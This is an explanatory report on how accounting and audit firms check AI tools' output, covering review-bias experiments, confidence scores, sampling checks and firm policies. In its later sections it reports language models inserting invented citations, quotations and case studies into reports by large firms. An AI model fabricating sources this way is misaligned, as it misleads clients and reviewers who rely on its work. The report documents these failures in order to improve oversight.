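A reviewer who reads the tool's answer before thinking about the question may adjust that answer only slightly. Psychologists call this anchoring. If the tool estimates that the shop will return 4 of the 100 tables, an accountant might raise the figure to 5, although she would have estimated 8 from the same records without seeing the tool's answer. At £400 a table, the three-table difference adds £1,200 to revenue.

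Reviewers can also rely on the tool's answer instead of looking carefully for information themselves. Peters (2022), in *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, predicted that auditors would use cues from automated tools in this way, and reports findings consistent with that prediction.

Auditors may also be less critical of a test that somebody else designed. In a 2025 experiment by Li, Gold, Brazel and Leiby, a data test that auditors had either developed or inherited revealed a warning sign of fraud. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that 54% of those who developed the test said more work was needed and went to their supervisor or the client's management, compared with 26% of those who inherited it. The researchers attribute the difference to people feeling less ownership of a test they didn't create, according to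 the abstract published by NC State.

The test was not an AI tool, but anyone who reviews an AI tool's work also inherits a procedure she didn't design. The 28-point difference suggests that she may do too little about a warning even if the tool shows it to her. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments to test the related idea that letting generative AI do one audit task makes auditors less motivated and weakens their judgement in the next, but they report no results.

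### Choi and Xie's field study

Much of the evidence on how accountants use AI at work comes from a 2025 study by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT. They surveyed 277 accountants and worked with a company that makes AI accounting software to analyse hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. According to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economics blog post that quotes the working paper, the surveys took place in November 2024 and March 2025. Nine of the accountants worked for the partner company, and nearly all the others used its software.

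| Measure | Difference for accountants who used AI | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clients supported per week | 55% more | Whether their clients were simpler |
| Share of time on data entry | 8.5 percentage points less for extensive users, or about 3.5 hours a week | Whether they spent enough of the time on checking |
| Monthly close | 7.5 days sooner | Whether the books were correct |
| Different accounts used in the ledger | 12% more | Whether each cost was in the right account |

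By the blog's calculation, the average time to close the books fell about 35%, from 21.6 days after month-end to 14.1. Accountants who used AI also spent more time on quality assurance and talking to clients. Choi and Xie treat the more detailed ledgers and faster closing as improvements in reporting quality. Both help a business owner, but neither measures accuracy. For example, a tool can divide travel costs among five accounts and still put several of them in the wrong one.

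The comparisons may also depend on small groups. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that about 10% of those surveyed used AI in their daily routines and another 10% had never tried it, which is roughly 28 people in each group.

### How accountants responded to low confidence scores

Choi and Xie examined what accountants did when the software gave its suggestions low confidence scores. Experienced accountants were more likely to step in. Murray (2025) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* that junior staff were more likely to accept the output, even when the software had flagged it as uncertain, and gained less from using AI.

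According to CFO Dive, the researchers think junior staff may mistakenly accept suggestions with low confidence scores or make too little use of the AI's help. Experience didn't remove the problem. MIT Sloan quotes a broader finding that accountants tended to follow the AI's suggestions on uncertain transactions.

Accountants with one standard deviation more experience also used AI 6% more for categorising transactions and 3% less for accruals. This looks like good judgement, since models have done worse on accruals than on simple categories in the benchmarks.

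It is less clear why experienced accountants stepped in more often. They may understand the scores better, as MIT Sloan suggests, or know the clients well enough to recognise a wrong category. They may also feel freer to overrule software that their employer has paid for. Stepping in more often doesn't prove that their changes were correct, because they could have replaced correct categories with wrong ones.

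### Correlation and the missing experiment

The accountants in the field study were not assigned to AI at random. Well-organised firms may adopt new software earlier and would probably have closed their books sooner anyway. A firm that serves small shops can handle more clients per week than one that serves builders with long contracts. These differences could explain some or all of the 55% and the 7.5 days.

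The study's registration shows that the researchers knew about this problem. Choi and Xie originally planned a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI (*Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, 2024). By April 2025 they planned instead to use the partner company's field data and add an experiment with about 300 accountants, partly because the firms in the field data had chosen to use AI (*Human + AI in Accounting*, 2025).

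Only 100 of the 300 people would take part in the main comparison, 50 with AI and 50 without. The other 200 would answer surveys. A comparison between groups of 50 can reliably detect only fairly large differences, especially in something as variable as the number of errors a person catches.

The registry entry gives no results and lists the experiment as still in development. The working paper reports only a pilot, in which AI help was randomly assigned. Participants who received it categorised transactions faster and more accurately. The pilot is better evidence of cause than the field data, but it covers categorisation, where AI tools tend to do best. It doesn't show that AI causes a firm to close its books a week earlier or serve 55% more clients.

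### The same errors under three labels

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on review. They gave 813 managers in finance and human resources five documents with built-in errors, and 20 minutes to check as many as they could. Finance managers received budget documents and HR managers received job descriptions. They told each manager, at random, that the drafts came from an AI tool the manager had used, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

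The main score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of her flags that pointed to real errors. Managers who thought the drafts came from an AI tool averaged 0.48. A manager who caught 40% of the errors and raised one false alarm for every real error would score 0.44. Experienced managers who review documents as part of their jobs therefore missed many errors, although the time limit probably made this worse.

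On average, the label made no statistically significant difference. This is some evidence against the idea that people generally check a machine's work less carefully than a colleague's. A firm that blames automation bias for every missed error may be overlooking how difficult reviewing is.

The "AI employee" label did seem to matter in organisations that already list AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts. About 23% of the 1,261 managers in the initial survey worked in one. Compared with the "AI tool" label, it lowered these managers' review score by 0.07 from 0.44, or about 16%, and the share of responsibility they assigned to themselves by 9 percentage points. It also raised their likelihood of requesting another review by 22 percentage points, from 50%, even though the request could cost them money if they had already caught most of the errors.

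In an accounting firm, this pattern could mean a manager checks a file less carefully because a partner will look at it later, while the partner assumes the manager has checked it. The result is less certain than the whole-sample average. If the 23% also applies to those who completed the experiment, this group had fewer than 200 managers divided among three labels. Organisations that put AI agents on their organisation charts may also differ in other ways, and the paper is a preliminary draft. Even so, a firm loses nothing by calling its software a tool and naming the person who must check its output.

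### When auditors reject good advice

Under-reliance can do as much damage as automation bias. "Algorithm aversion" is the tendency to discount a computer's advice more than identical advice from a person.

*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* tested this with 170 audit seniors (auditors with a few years' experience). They examined a bank's allowance for loan losses, the amount it sets aside for loans that customers may not repay. Evidence from the auditors' own firm suggested that the allowance was too low, which would make the bank's profit too high. The researchers told some auditors that the evidence came from the firm's human valuation specialists, and told the others that it came from the firm's AI system. Both groups received the same description of how accurate and reliable the evidence was.

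The experiment also varied how the bank had made its estimate. In one version, loan officers and analysts had used their judgement and a variety of methods. In the other, the bank had applied detailed market data in a uniform way, which looked more rigorous even though the bank had still chosen the data. In this second version, auditors proposed smaller corrections when the contradictory evidence came from AI than when it came from people. They showed no such aversion to AI when the bank's method depended more obviously on judgement.

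Newer experiments suggest that auditors' feelings about their own skills can affect how they use AI. In *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026), highly experienced auditors assessed a client's aggressive discount rate, which converts future cash into today's value. A lower rate gives a higher value. For example, £1 million due in five years is worth about £681,000 today at 8% but £621,000 at 10%. A valuation specialist challenged the client's rate, and the researchers varied only how heavily the specialist had relied on AI.

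Before the task, some auditors wrote about their strongest professional skill and others about their weakest, which was often data analysis or IT. Those who wrote about their weakest skill gave less weight to the specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI. They also rated the specialist as less competent, although the specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same. Auditors who wrote about their strongest skill did not discount the advice. A second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about their journey to work. Auditors who wrote about their strengths gave the AI-based advice more weight than this group did.

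The researchers recruited the auditors through major firms in the Netherlands and had them work in person, supervised and with pen and paper, to avoid distractions (Moone 2026, in *Study*). One researcher calls the effects "really strong", but neither Moone nor the researchers' own article gives a figure, so a firm can't tell how much difference the writing exercise would make in an ordinary audit.

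In both of these studies, auditors who rejected the AI-based evidence became more likely to accept the client's optimistic figure. Telling auditors to "be more sceptical of AI" could therefore weaken an audit if the AI has found a genuine problem. It would be better to tell them to require the same evidence from the tool, the client and the specialist.

### Forming a view first

Research outside accounting supports the FRC's suggestion that reviewers write down their own view before they see the tool's output. *Trusting the Tool* cites work showing that people rely less on wrong AI advice if they have to decide first.

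Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, build this into a procedure for accountants. The accountant records her own estimate, reads the tool's answer with links to its sources, checks the evidence and reasoning, and then documents her conclusion. They have not tested whether the procedure improves accountants' judgement, and they point out several ways it could fail. An accountant may become attached to a wrong first estimate. Compulsory checks also take time, and people may fill in the boxes after they have already decided.

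Forming a view first therefore works best for a few important judgements. Estimating the table returns might take ten minutes and could change profit by thousands of pounds. Writing down a guess for each of 300 subscription payments would take hours and achieve almost nothing. The software also has to hide its answer until she has entered hers, so that her estimate is independent.

### Tracing figures to their source

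According to *Trusting the Tool*, an AI tool's explanations can make people rely on it too much, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem. For example, a link to page 9 of a contract lets a reviewer confirm a refund clause in a minute. A page of reasoning about whether a company can survive may sound convincing, but the reviewer would have to redo most of the analysis to check it properly.

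Huang and colleagues tested how well a search program could find the source of 18 figures in the annual reports of three banks, which ran to 1,406 pages in total. The program ranked the correct page first for 13 figures and in the top three for all 18. Adding a check that the value, period and unit appeared together did not improve these results. Even on the correct page, somebody still has to confirm the right cell in the table, because a page of a bank's accounts may contain dozens of numbers.

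Tracing is a strong check on invented figures and copying errors, and it doesn't require the reviewer to trust the tool. But it can't reveal something the tool left out, such as a refund clause.

### Planting known errors

A firm can also add known errors to a sample of work and count how many the reviewer catches. Airport security uses a similar method, showing screeners images of weapons that aren't in the luggage. This could help when errors are rare, because it gives the reviewer something to find and lets the firm tell her afterwards what she missed. But without evidence from accounting firms, nobody can say whether it would make reviewers more accurate in their ordinary work.

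Planting errors is more clearly useful for estimating how many errors a reviewer misses. Suppose the firm plants 40 errors and the reviewer finds 28, or 70%. She also finds 14 real errors. If the real errors were about as hard to spot, there were probably about 20 of them, and 6 are still in the books. But with only 40 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 55% to 82%.

Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble real ones. A reviewer who catches every misspelled supplier name may still miss a saw wrongly recorded as a repair. The firm should plant the errors in copies of the files, or keep a list of them and remove every one before anyone relies on the work.

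### When a confidence score helps

A confidence score directs reviewers to the right items only if it matches the tool's actual accuracy. Suppose two tools each code 1,000 transactions and make 100 errors. Both score 200 items at 0.60 and the other 800 at 0.975. A reviewer checks the 200 low-scoring items and corrects every error among them.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 200 items scored 0.60 | 80 | 20 |
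| Errors in the 800 items scored 0.975 | 20 | 80 |
| Actual accuracy of low-scoring items | 60% | 90% |
| Actual accuracy of high-scoring items | 97.5% | 90% |
| Errors left after the review | 20 | 80 |

Tool A's scores are accurate, and the review removes 80% of its errors. Tool B looks the same on screen, but its scores are unrelated to where its errors are, so the reviewer would have caught as many, on average, by choosing 200 items at random. The scores could even make the review worse, because they give her a reason to ignore the items where most of the errors are.

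Confidence scores can be accurate without helping a reviewer find errors. If a tool gives every item a score of 0.90 and gets 90% of them right, its scores match its accuracy but don't show the reviewer which items to check. A useful score also has to separate likely errors from items that are probably correct.

Language models can make this more confusing. A model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, and some products may turn these figures into a score. Huang and colleagues warn that this likelihood is not the probability that an accounting conclusion is correct. A model may assign a high likelihood to "maintenance" after "Northgate" because the two have often appeared together, even if this month's invoice is for a new machine.

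A firm should test a tool's scores before it teaches anyone to rely on them or uses them to decide which work people see. Training junior staff to respect low scores, as Choi and Xie's findings might suggest, would help with Tool A but not with Tool B, where a junior who ignored the scores and read a random selection would do no worse.

### A second model as checker

A second AI model can read everything without fatigue, but it may miss errors for the same reasons the first model made them. Suppose the first model makes 100 errors. If the second catches 70% of them, 30 remain. But if 50 of the errors come from a misunderstanding that both models share, the second might catch only 5 of those and 35 of the others, leaving 60.

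The checker may also defer to the tool it is supposed to check. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether a language model looking for security weaknesses in code relies too much on another program's reports that the code is safe. It also tries remedies that researchers have used with people, including making the model commit to an answer first.

An accounting firm can apply the same idea by giving the second model the contract without the first model's summary. A person then reviews any differences between the two models' answers. This costs more than asking the second model whether the first answer looks right, but it leaves the second model no answer to copy. The firm should still test the pair on contracts with known answers.

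## How firms divide work between AI tools and people

No accounting firm can check everything closely, so each has to decide which output a person reviews, who reviews it and for how long. Firms use four main arrangements, often in combination. The table applies each one to the joinery company's books.

| Arrangement | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A named person checks every output | The bookkeeper approves each coded transaction under her own name | Errors she passes because she is tired or hurried |
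| Only exceptions go to a person | She sees the items the tool marks as doubtful | Errors the tool makes with high confidence |
| Review depth rises with consequence | She glances at a £60 subscription, and an accountant examines the £12,000 saw | Small errors that add up |
| A central team approves tools and prompts | Specialists test the tool and write its instructions before anyone uses it | Facts about this client, and changes after the test |

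### A named person checks every output

KPMG and RSM both said in 2024 interviews for Accounting Today's *AI in accounting* that they require people to review AI output. At KPMG in the United States, each professional is responsible for what their AI assistants produce, and a person must review any output the firm uses, whether or not a client will see it. RSM's written policy requires a person to review and approve everything it sends to clients. If a tool recommends changes to a client's internal checks, the person who used the tool reviews the recommendations first, then a senior colleague, then a manager, director or partner.

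These are policies, described by people who help run them. Neither firm gave figures for how often staff follow the policy or how many errors they catch.

The policy makes it easy to tell who approved a piece of work, but it doesn't ensure that the person read it. David Wood, an accounting professor at Brigham Young University, told Accounting Today that people given a routine task tend to click through it without thinking. Enrico Palmerino, the founder of the bookkeeping software company Botkeeper, said that correcting the tool might take a user 5 to 15 minutes, so users often let the mistake go. Suppose a bookkeeper has 200 items to approve at ten seconds each. Approving them all would take about 33 minutes, but six corrections at ten minutes each would add an hour. A firm that judges her by how quickly she clears the list discourages her from correcting mistakes.

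Several layers of review may also include only one check against the source document. If the tool's user opens the contract, the senior reads the tool's summary and the partner reads a memo based on it, only the user can notice that the summary omits a refund clause. The firm should therefore specify which reviewer opens the source document.

### Only exceptions go to a person

The US accounting firm Armanino has a cash-flow tool that sorts tens of thousands of transactions into categories and gives each one a confidence score. Staff review the results, checking those with low scores most closely. If a reviewer leaves an entry unchanged, the tool learns from it and scores similar entries higher in future. This works well when the reviewer has checked the entry and agreed with it, but if she never opened it, the tool may learn to repeat a mistake and give it a higher score. Software can avoid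 this by recording "confirmed" and "not reviewed" separately.

Botkeeper went further, reducing human review in stages. At first its staff reviewed every recommendation the software made. Later they reviewed only transactions with a confidence score below 99%. Since April 2024 nobody has routinely evaluated individual decisions, although fixed rules still limit what the software can do. Palmerino said the models had become accurate enough to justify the change, but he was describing his own product and offered no error rates.

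### Sending 300 of 2,000 transactions to a reviewer

Suppose a bookkeeping firm's tool codes 2,000 transactions a month. It rates 1,700 of them as high-confidence and gets 1% of these wrong. It rates the other 300 as low-confidence and gets 15% wrong. Reviewers see only the 300 and catch 80% of the errors.

| | High confidence | Low confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 1,700 | 300 | 2,000 |
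| Errors before review | 17 | 45 | 62 |
| Errors corrected | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Errors left | 17 | 9 | 26 |

The reviewers look at only 15% of the transactions but correct 58% of the errors. Of the 26 errors that remain, 17 are in transactions nobody opened, so they would remain even if the reviewers caught every error in the transactions they checked.

The firm could add a random check of 100 high-confidence transactions each month. On average these would contain one error, and in more than a third of months they would contain none. The check would correct few errors, but its purpose is to measure the error rate. One month's result gives only a rough estimate. If the reviewer finds no errors in 100 items, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 50 errors among the 1,700. After a year she will have checked 1,200 items. If 12 of them were wrong, the firm could be fairly sure that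 the rate was between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

A monthly sample also detects sudden changes well. If the vendor updates the tool and its error rate on high-confidence items jumps to 8%, the next sample should contain about eight errors. Whoever checks the sample needs to work from the invoices, because every missed error makes the tool look better than it is.

Neither check depends on the size of an error, so the firm also needs a rule for large items. Suppose 40 of the high-confidence transactions are for £5,000 or more, and the tool got two of them wrong. It posted a £12,000 saw to the repairs account and charged a £7,000 insurance premium to a single month. The other 15 high-confidence errors average £80. If the reviewer examines all 40 large items and finds both mistakes, the number of high-confidence errors falls only from 17 to 15, but their total value falls from £20,200 to £1,200. The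 random check would have had about a 6% chance of including the saw.

A rule based on size has gaps too. It doesn't catch a small payment to a director's private company, and it can't catch a bill that nobody entered, because a missing bill has no amount in the books. The firm could also have a person review certain items of any size, such as the first payment to a new supplier and any payment after a change of bank details.

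With all three checks, the reviewers look at 440 items. At two minutes each, that takes just under 15 hours, compared with 67 hours for all 2,000. About 24 errors would remain. A full review would leave 12 if the reviewers still caught 80% of the errors, which is doubtful when only 3% of the items are wrong.

### Review depth rises with consequence

RSM treats its three levels of review as a minimum. Its AI models search the US tax code and the firm's memos to draft papers on tax positions. The user and the user's supervisors read these papers, and so do tax experts. A general manager might not recognise that a well-written argument makes no sense in law, but an expert may.

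According to TechRadar's *Think your ChatGPT queries are long?*, KPMG Australia allows only licensed tax agents to operate its TaxBot. The tool asks for several pieces of information, consults human experts and then drafts a 25-page document of tax advice. The agent who receives the draft is therefore qualified to challenge it. But a licence doesn't give the agent more time to check the draft, and the person who asked for it may not be the best person to critique it.

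A firm that grades work by the consequences of an error needs to know how the work will be used. Suppose a bookkeeper asks a tool to summarise a maintenance contract before a meeting, and skims the result because little depends on it. Three months later a colleague finds the summary in the file and uses it to calculate a prepayment for the annual accounts, although nobody has checked it carefully enough for that purpose. If the summary had been labelled "not checked against the contract", the colleague would know to go back to the original.

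### A central team approves tools and prompts

KPMG's "Trusted AI Council" writes guidelines, tests the firm's models and publishes a report card on each one. Each day it also checks a dashboard of what staff put into generative AI tools, and what comes out, for improper use. In June 2025 KPMG launched an international platform with 50 AI assistants and chatbots and nearly a thousand more in development (KPMG, 2025). The firm says it assesses every one against ten principles before giving it a "Trusted AI stamp".

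The principles include fairness, privacy and accountability. A tool could satisfy all of them and still misread one lease in 20, so a reviewer needs to know how the tool performed on work like hers as well as whether it has been approved.

According to CFO Brew (2025), PwC puts its AI tools through what it calls an extensive governance process and many pilots before release, then uses a system to measure their performance every day. It also checks whether they are still worth having. A PwC executive said the problem a tool solves may no longer matter two or three years later, and that the firm is ready to drop tools when that happens.

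Central teams can write the prompts as well. KPMG Australia spent months on a 100-page prompt for TaxBot. Specialists can test a shared prompt far more thoroughly than a busy adviser can test her own, but a mistake in the shared prompt could affect every client's advice until someone notices.

Central approval resembles the certification that the FRC recommends for audit tools. Both are limited because the specialists don't know the client. Central approval also covers only tools the firm knows about, and in one survey about a third of tax and audit staff admitted using unauthorised ones.

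### KPMG's plan for routine audit tests

Routine audit tests are the simpler checks on whether transactions happened and whether the client recorded them correctly. For example, an auditor tests an expense by comparing the entry with the invoice. Auditors have traditionally chosen a sample, copied the details into a spreadsheet and marked each item as a pass or fail.

KPMG wants AI agents to do this. In April 2025 KPMG (2025) announced agents that help to test expenses and search for bills the client has left out. A year later the firm said it planned to remove people from routine testing altogether, as Maurer (2026), in *In This Critical Part of Audits, the Accountant’s Role Is Shrinking Fast*, reports. His article and later accounts of it contain several dates, which refer to different things:

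| Date | What KPMG or others expect |
|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | KPMG starts a pilot |
| 2027 | Agents fully take over certain tests at KPMG |
| 2028 or 2029 | KPMG assigns no human team to routine testing |
| 2029 | Agents contribute 20–30% of a typical audit, according to some leaders of the Big Four firms |

KPMG's presentation gave the third date as "within two to three years" of April 2026. Going Concern's *KPMG Plans to Hand Routine Testing Off to AI* reported this as "2029 or thereabouts", the later end of that range. The 20–30% estimate also refers to 2029, but it covers the whole audit and isn't KPMG's target.

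KPMG plans to remove people from testing, but its auditors would still review the tests, work on collecting data and assess risks. At the time of the announcement, people gave each agent a limited task, evaluated the result and passed it to the next agent. Under the plan, an "orchestration agent" would manage the others, possibly more than 20. In the FRC's terms, KPMG appears to be giving up some oversight during the work and relying more on review at the end. If one agent matches an invoice to the wrong payment, several others may use the result before a person sees it.

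The plan also assumes that a firm can tell in advance which tests are routine. One reader of Going Concern objected that all testing is routine "until you find a problem". KPMG could answer that agents will refer problems to people, but agents can only refer the problems they recognise.

### The 100-agent trial

KPMG's UK trial, Project Exponential, went further by using agents on every part of one audit. A team built more than 100 agents in four months for an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized companies on the London stock market. Two partners and a director worked with senior managers and junior staff to build and run the agents, according to The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026).

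In KPMG's experimental audit, AI agents gathered and analysed data, documented the work and drafted conclusions. They passed work to one another and could suggest next steps. People supplied information about the business and its previous audits, and challenged the agents' conclusions. A partner then signed off the experimental audit as an exercise, but KPMG didn't rely on it when signing the real opinion.

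In *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans* (Ingham, 2026), Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, said the agents could work in more depth than the regular team because they processed large sets of data much faster. The accountant stepped in because an agent had failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. That task resembles the ones on which models did worst in benchmarks, because it requires applying rules to facts and noticing what is missing.

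Burnet also said the AI audit agreed with the normal audit "in most cases". KPMG has not given a number, and the agreement is hard to interpret because the agents had information from previous audits, which would have helped them reach similar conclusions. Both audits could also have missed the same thing, and either could have been right where they differed. The disagreements are probably the most useful result, because other firms could learn what to check if KPMG published them and explained which audit was right each time.

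The system records which characters of each document the agents used, and when. A reviewer could use these records to trace a figure back to its page, but there would be far more of them than anyone could read, so she would need to know which ones to open.

The next audits in the trial will be larger, but Burnet said the technology wasn't ready for thousands of audits and that few companies had clean enough data. She doesn't believe AI will ever run an audit, and describes KPMG's approach as "AI-enabled, human assured". That may well be her honest view, but it also suits a firm that sells auditors' judgement.

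### How PwC and EY compare

PwC and EY have made similar announcements, although they measure progress differently.

| Firm | Stated plan | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG | No human team on routine tests by 2028 or 2029 | Review tests, work on data collection, assess risks |
| PwC | AI tools across every stage of the audit by 2026 | Direct, supervise and review the work |
| EY | AI supports all audit activities by 2028 | Review working papers that agents prepare |

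PwC's date comes from Scottish Financial News' *PwC expects end-to-end AI audit automation within the year*. A firm can have an AI tool at every stage of an audit while people still do most of the work, so PwC's plan may not be the most ambitious, even though it sounds that way. KPMG's plan covers a smaller part of the audit but gives AI more of the work in that part.

PwC has also run several "parallel audits", in which it uses AI extensively without relying on the results. One of its tools matches information between two sets of records. By April 2026 it could read 30 types of document, up from only basic PDFs six months earlier. PwC is now trying agents on harder tests, such as checking whether a drug company has correctly recorded revenue that is subject to rebates. Like the revenue from the joinery company's returnable tables, this revenue depends on an estimate, so the reviewer will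 need to know much more than whether two documents match.

EY (2026) has gone furthest in making agents available, by building them into the software that 130,000 of its staff use on 160,000 audits. But it hasn't published figures for how much of the work the agents do. EY is also piloting agents that deal directly with the client's agents. EY's agent asks for supporting documents, the client's agent collects and sends them, and EY's agent prepares a working paper for a person to review. This could save weeks of emails. But if the client's agent picks the wrong invoice or sends a summary instead of the original, the working paper may still look complete, so the reviewer should be able to open the original documents and establish where they came from.

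Deloitte is more cautious in public. It told Maurer that agents enhance an auditor's abilities and don't replace her. (Deloitte sponsors the section of the *Wall Street Journal* that covers finance chiefs, as his article discloses.)

These plans are ahead of ordinary practice. In a Gartner survey reported by ITPro, 93% of audit leaders used AI in some way, mostly for research, planning and drafting, but only 30% used it for testing or writing audit code. Gartner's figures seem to describe companies' internal audit departments more than firms like KPMG. Some clients also have doubts. The Centre for Public Interest Audit, a research group for large audit firms, found that 23% of audit committee chairs had "limited" confidence in AI.

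### Deloitte Australia's refunded report

The best-known failure to check AI output at a large accounting firm happened in consulting, not in an audit. In 2025 Deloitte Australia produced a report on the welfare system for a government department, under a contract worth A$440,000 according to IFA's *Avoiding your own Deloitte AI moment* (2025). The report contained three invented citations and an invented quotation from a judge, according to Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services*. Deloitte repaid only part of the contract's value, though Raconteur gives the refund as the full A$440,000.

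Little is known about how Deloitte reviewed the report. An academic outside the firm spotted the errors after the department had published it. Either nobody at Deloitte or the department had opened the false references, or anyone who did took no action, and it isn't publicly known which. Deloitte then supplied a corrected version that removed the invented material and disclosed the team's use of a language model. The department said the report's recommendations hadn't changed. The corrections don't show whether Deloitte changed how it reviews other reports.

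The check that failed was simple. If a report has 100 references and each takes three minutes to open and compare with the text, one person can check them all in five hours. That person doesn't need accounting judgement to discover that a source doesn't exist. Firms can easily overlook this check because everyone assumes that whoever added a reference has read it.

Similar cases have followed at other large firms:

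- In November 2025 a Canadian news outlet reported at least four non-existent citations in a health workforce plan that Deloitte wrote for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador, at a cost of C$1.6 million.
- In 2026 GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI text, examined an EY Canada report on fraud in loyalty schemes. It concluded that 16 of the 27 citations were to sources that don't exist.
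- In June 2026 KPMG International withdrew a report on the benefits of AI. It contained false case studies about how the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service used the technology, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (2026).

GPTZero found the KPMG errors too. It has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but anyone can check whether a cited source exists. GPTZero's estimate of a 72% chance that AI wrote the whole EY report is harder to verify.

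Gaetano wrote in *False info, real problems* (September 2026) that even the world's largest accounting firms had not brought AI hallucinations under control. The cases support him, with two caveats. The two Canadian reports date from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show whether firms learned from the Australian one. KPMG's US firm described the review policy, while the withdrawn report came from KPMG's international body. Even so, the KPMG network had a council, compulsory training and a rule about human review, and it published invented facts about well-known organisations.

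The cases also don't show how often AI errors get into audits. Anyone can check the footnotes of a published report, but the working papers behind an audit are confidential, so an invented source there could go unnoticed for years.

### Surveys of errors that reach clients

Macabacus, which sells review tools for financial documents, surveyed its users in finance and professional services. Under30CEO's *AI Guardrails Lag as 62% See Errors Reach Clients* reports these results:

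| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Use AI at least weekly for financial models and client presentations | 87% |
| Think an AI error reached a client or a senior colleague in the past year | 62% |
| Suspect that an error got into finished work unnoticed | 46% |
| Work in a firm with all four of Macabacus's recommended checks | 23% |

The 62% figure measures what respondents believe, and it includes errors that reached a senior colleague, who may have corrected them. The respondents were not mainly accountants. Under30CEO attributes the results to 75,000 users, which looks more like the size of the customer base than the number of people who answered.

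The 23% figure may also make firms look worse than they are, because it includes only firms that do all four of Macabacus's checks: a named reviewer, a list of approved tools, a check for factual accuracy and a check that the document matches the firm's brand. A firm that did the first three well but didn't check its logo and fonts would be in the other 77%.

Among analysts and associates, 43% felt more confident in the work they handed over, compared with 29% of vice presidents and directors. Junior staff may be leaving their checking to the people above them, or senior staff may know more about what can go wrong.

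In a survey by Workiva, which sells financial reporting software, 26% of leaders said their internal auditors had discovered AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company, while 84% trusted AI's accuracy even without a human check. These figures come second-hand from *Топ-10 ошибок ИИ в финансах*, an article by the Russian AI company SpeShu.AI, and need confirmation. If they are right, the gap between 26% and Macabacus's 62% is unsurprising, since people suspect many more errors than auditors find.

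Accountants also have to correct errors from AI tools their clients use. In a survey by the bookkeeping software company Dext, 31% of UK accountants and bookkeepers said they saw client mistakes every week that came from wrong or misleading AI advice, according to City AM's *Businesses are suffering financial losses from faulty AI advice*. The most common mistakes were misunderstood business expenses and wrong VAT claims. Dext benefits if businesses use accountants and their software instead of public chatbots, but the survey still gives reviewers a good reason to ask where a client's figures came from.

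### Review in a small practice

A small practice can't build agents or run a council, but its owner usually knows every client, and everyone can agree on a procedure in one meeting. Accountancy Age's *EY’s agentic AI pivot* suggests that it can also use the AI features in bookkeeping software from companies such as Xero and Iris, which leaves the technical work to those companies.

Suppose a practice consists of an owner, one other accountant and a bookkeeper. They could arrange their review like this:

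1. The owner writes one page that lists the approved tools, what staff may use each one for and who checks the result. It includes AI features in software the practice already had.
2. The bookkeeper checks every low-confidence transaction, every item above a set amount and every payment to a new supplier. The accountant checks a few high-confidence items at random.
3. The person who asked a tool for a draft is never the only one to check it. The checker starts with numbers, names, dates and citations, and compares them with the original documents.
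4. Before any advice goes out, someone looks up each technical claim in a trusted source, as ICAEW recommends.
5. Everyone records the errors they find in a shared spreadsheet, with the tool, the amount and the likely cause.

The owner and bookkeeper can use the spreadsheet to do some of a technical team's work. If it shows five machines in the repairs account over three months, the owner can send every Northgate invoice above £1,000 to the accountant. If the tool makes no mistakes with subscriptions all year, the bookkeeper can check fewer subscriptions.

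ACCA, an international accountancy body, directs its members to a free AI policy template. It also recommends that firms ask their indemnity insurer about the risks before adopting a policy. This is sensible because a firm could otherwise promise checks that it doesn't carry out.

An accountant who works alone has nobody to share the review with. She can separate drafting from checking by drafting with the tool in the afternoon and checking against the source documents the next morning. For a few difficult decisions, she could pay another practitioner to review the work, provided the client agrees to share the information. If she can't do either, she should use the tool only for tasks whose answers she can easily verify.

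### Whether review cancels the savings

Marek Kowalkiewicz, a professor at QUT Business School in Australia, recommends that professionals spend as long on AI-assisted work as they did before. He estimates that they used to spend 80% of their time creating a document and 20% checking it, and suggests reversing the proportions. For a ten-hour job, the choice looks like this:

| Method | Drafting | Checking | Total |
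|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 8 hours | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| With AI and the same amount of checking | 2 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| With AI and Kowalkiewicz's proportions | 2 hours | 8 hours | 10 hours |

He admits "seemingly no efficiency gain" in the last row, but expects the work to be much better. His proportions are a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, and they suit a report for a government minister better than a list of card payments.

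The time saved on the 2,000 transactions depends on how many a person checks. If checking a transaction takes two minutes, the same as coding it by hand, a full review saves no time. Checking only 440 saves about 52 hours a month but leaves about 12 more errors to deal with later than a full review would. If each error takes half an hour to find and correct, that takes up 6 of the 52 hours. One expensive mistake could cancel out the rest of the saving, which is another reason for the rule about large items.

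There is little evidence from real firms. KPMG Australia says that TaxBot does in a day what used to take two weeks, but this appears to refer to the draft, and the firm acknowledges that the benefits are hard to measure precisely. Choi and Xie found that accountants who used AI closed the books sooner, but did not show that AI was the cause. Erik Nakamura, finance chief of the US publisher Daily Journal, says in The Daily Upside's *Accounting’s AI Boom Is Widening the Experience Gap* that savings "do not eliminate review; they change where the effort goes".

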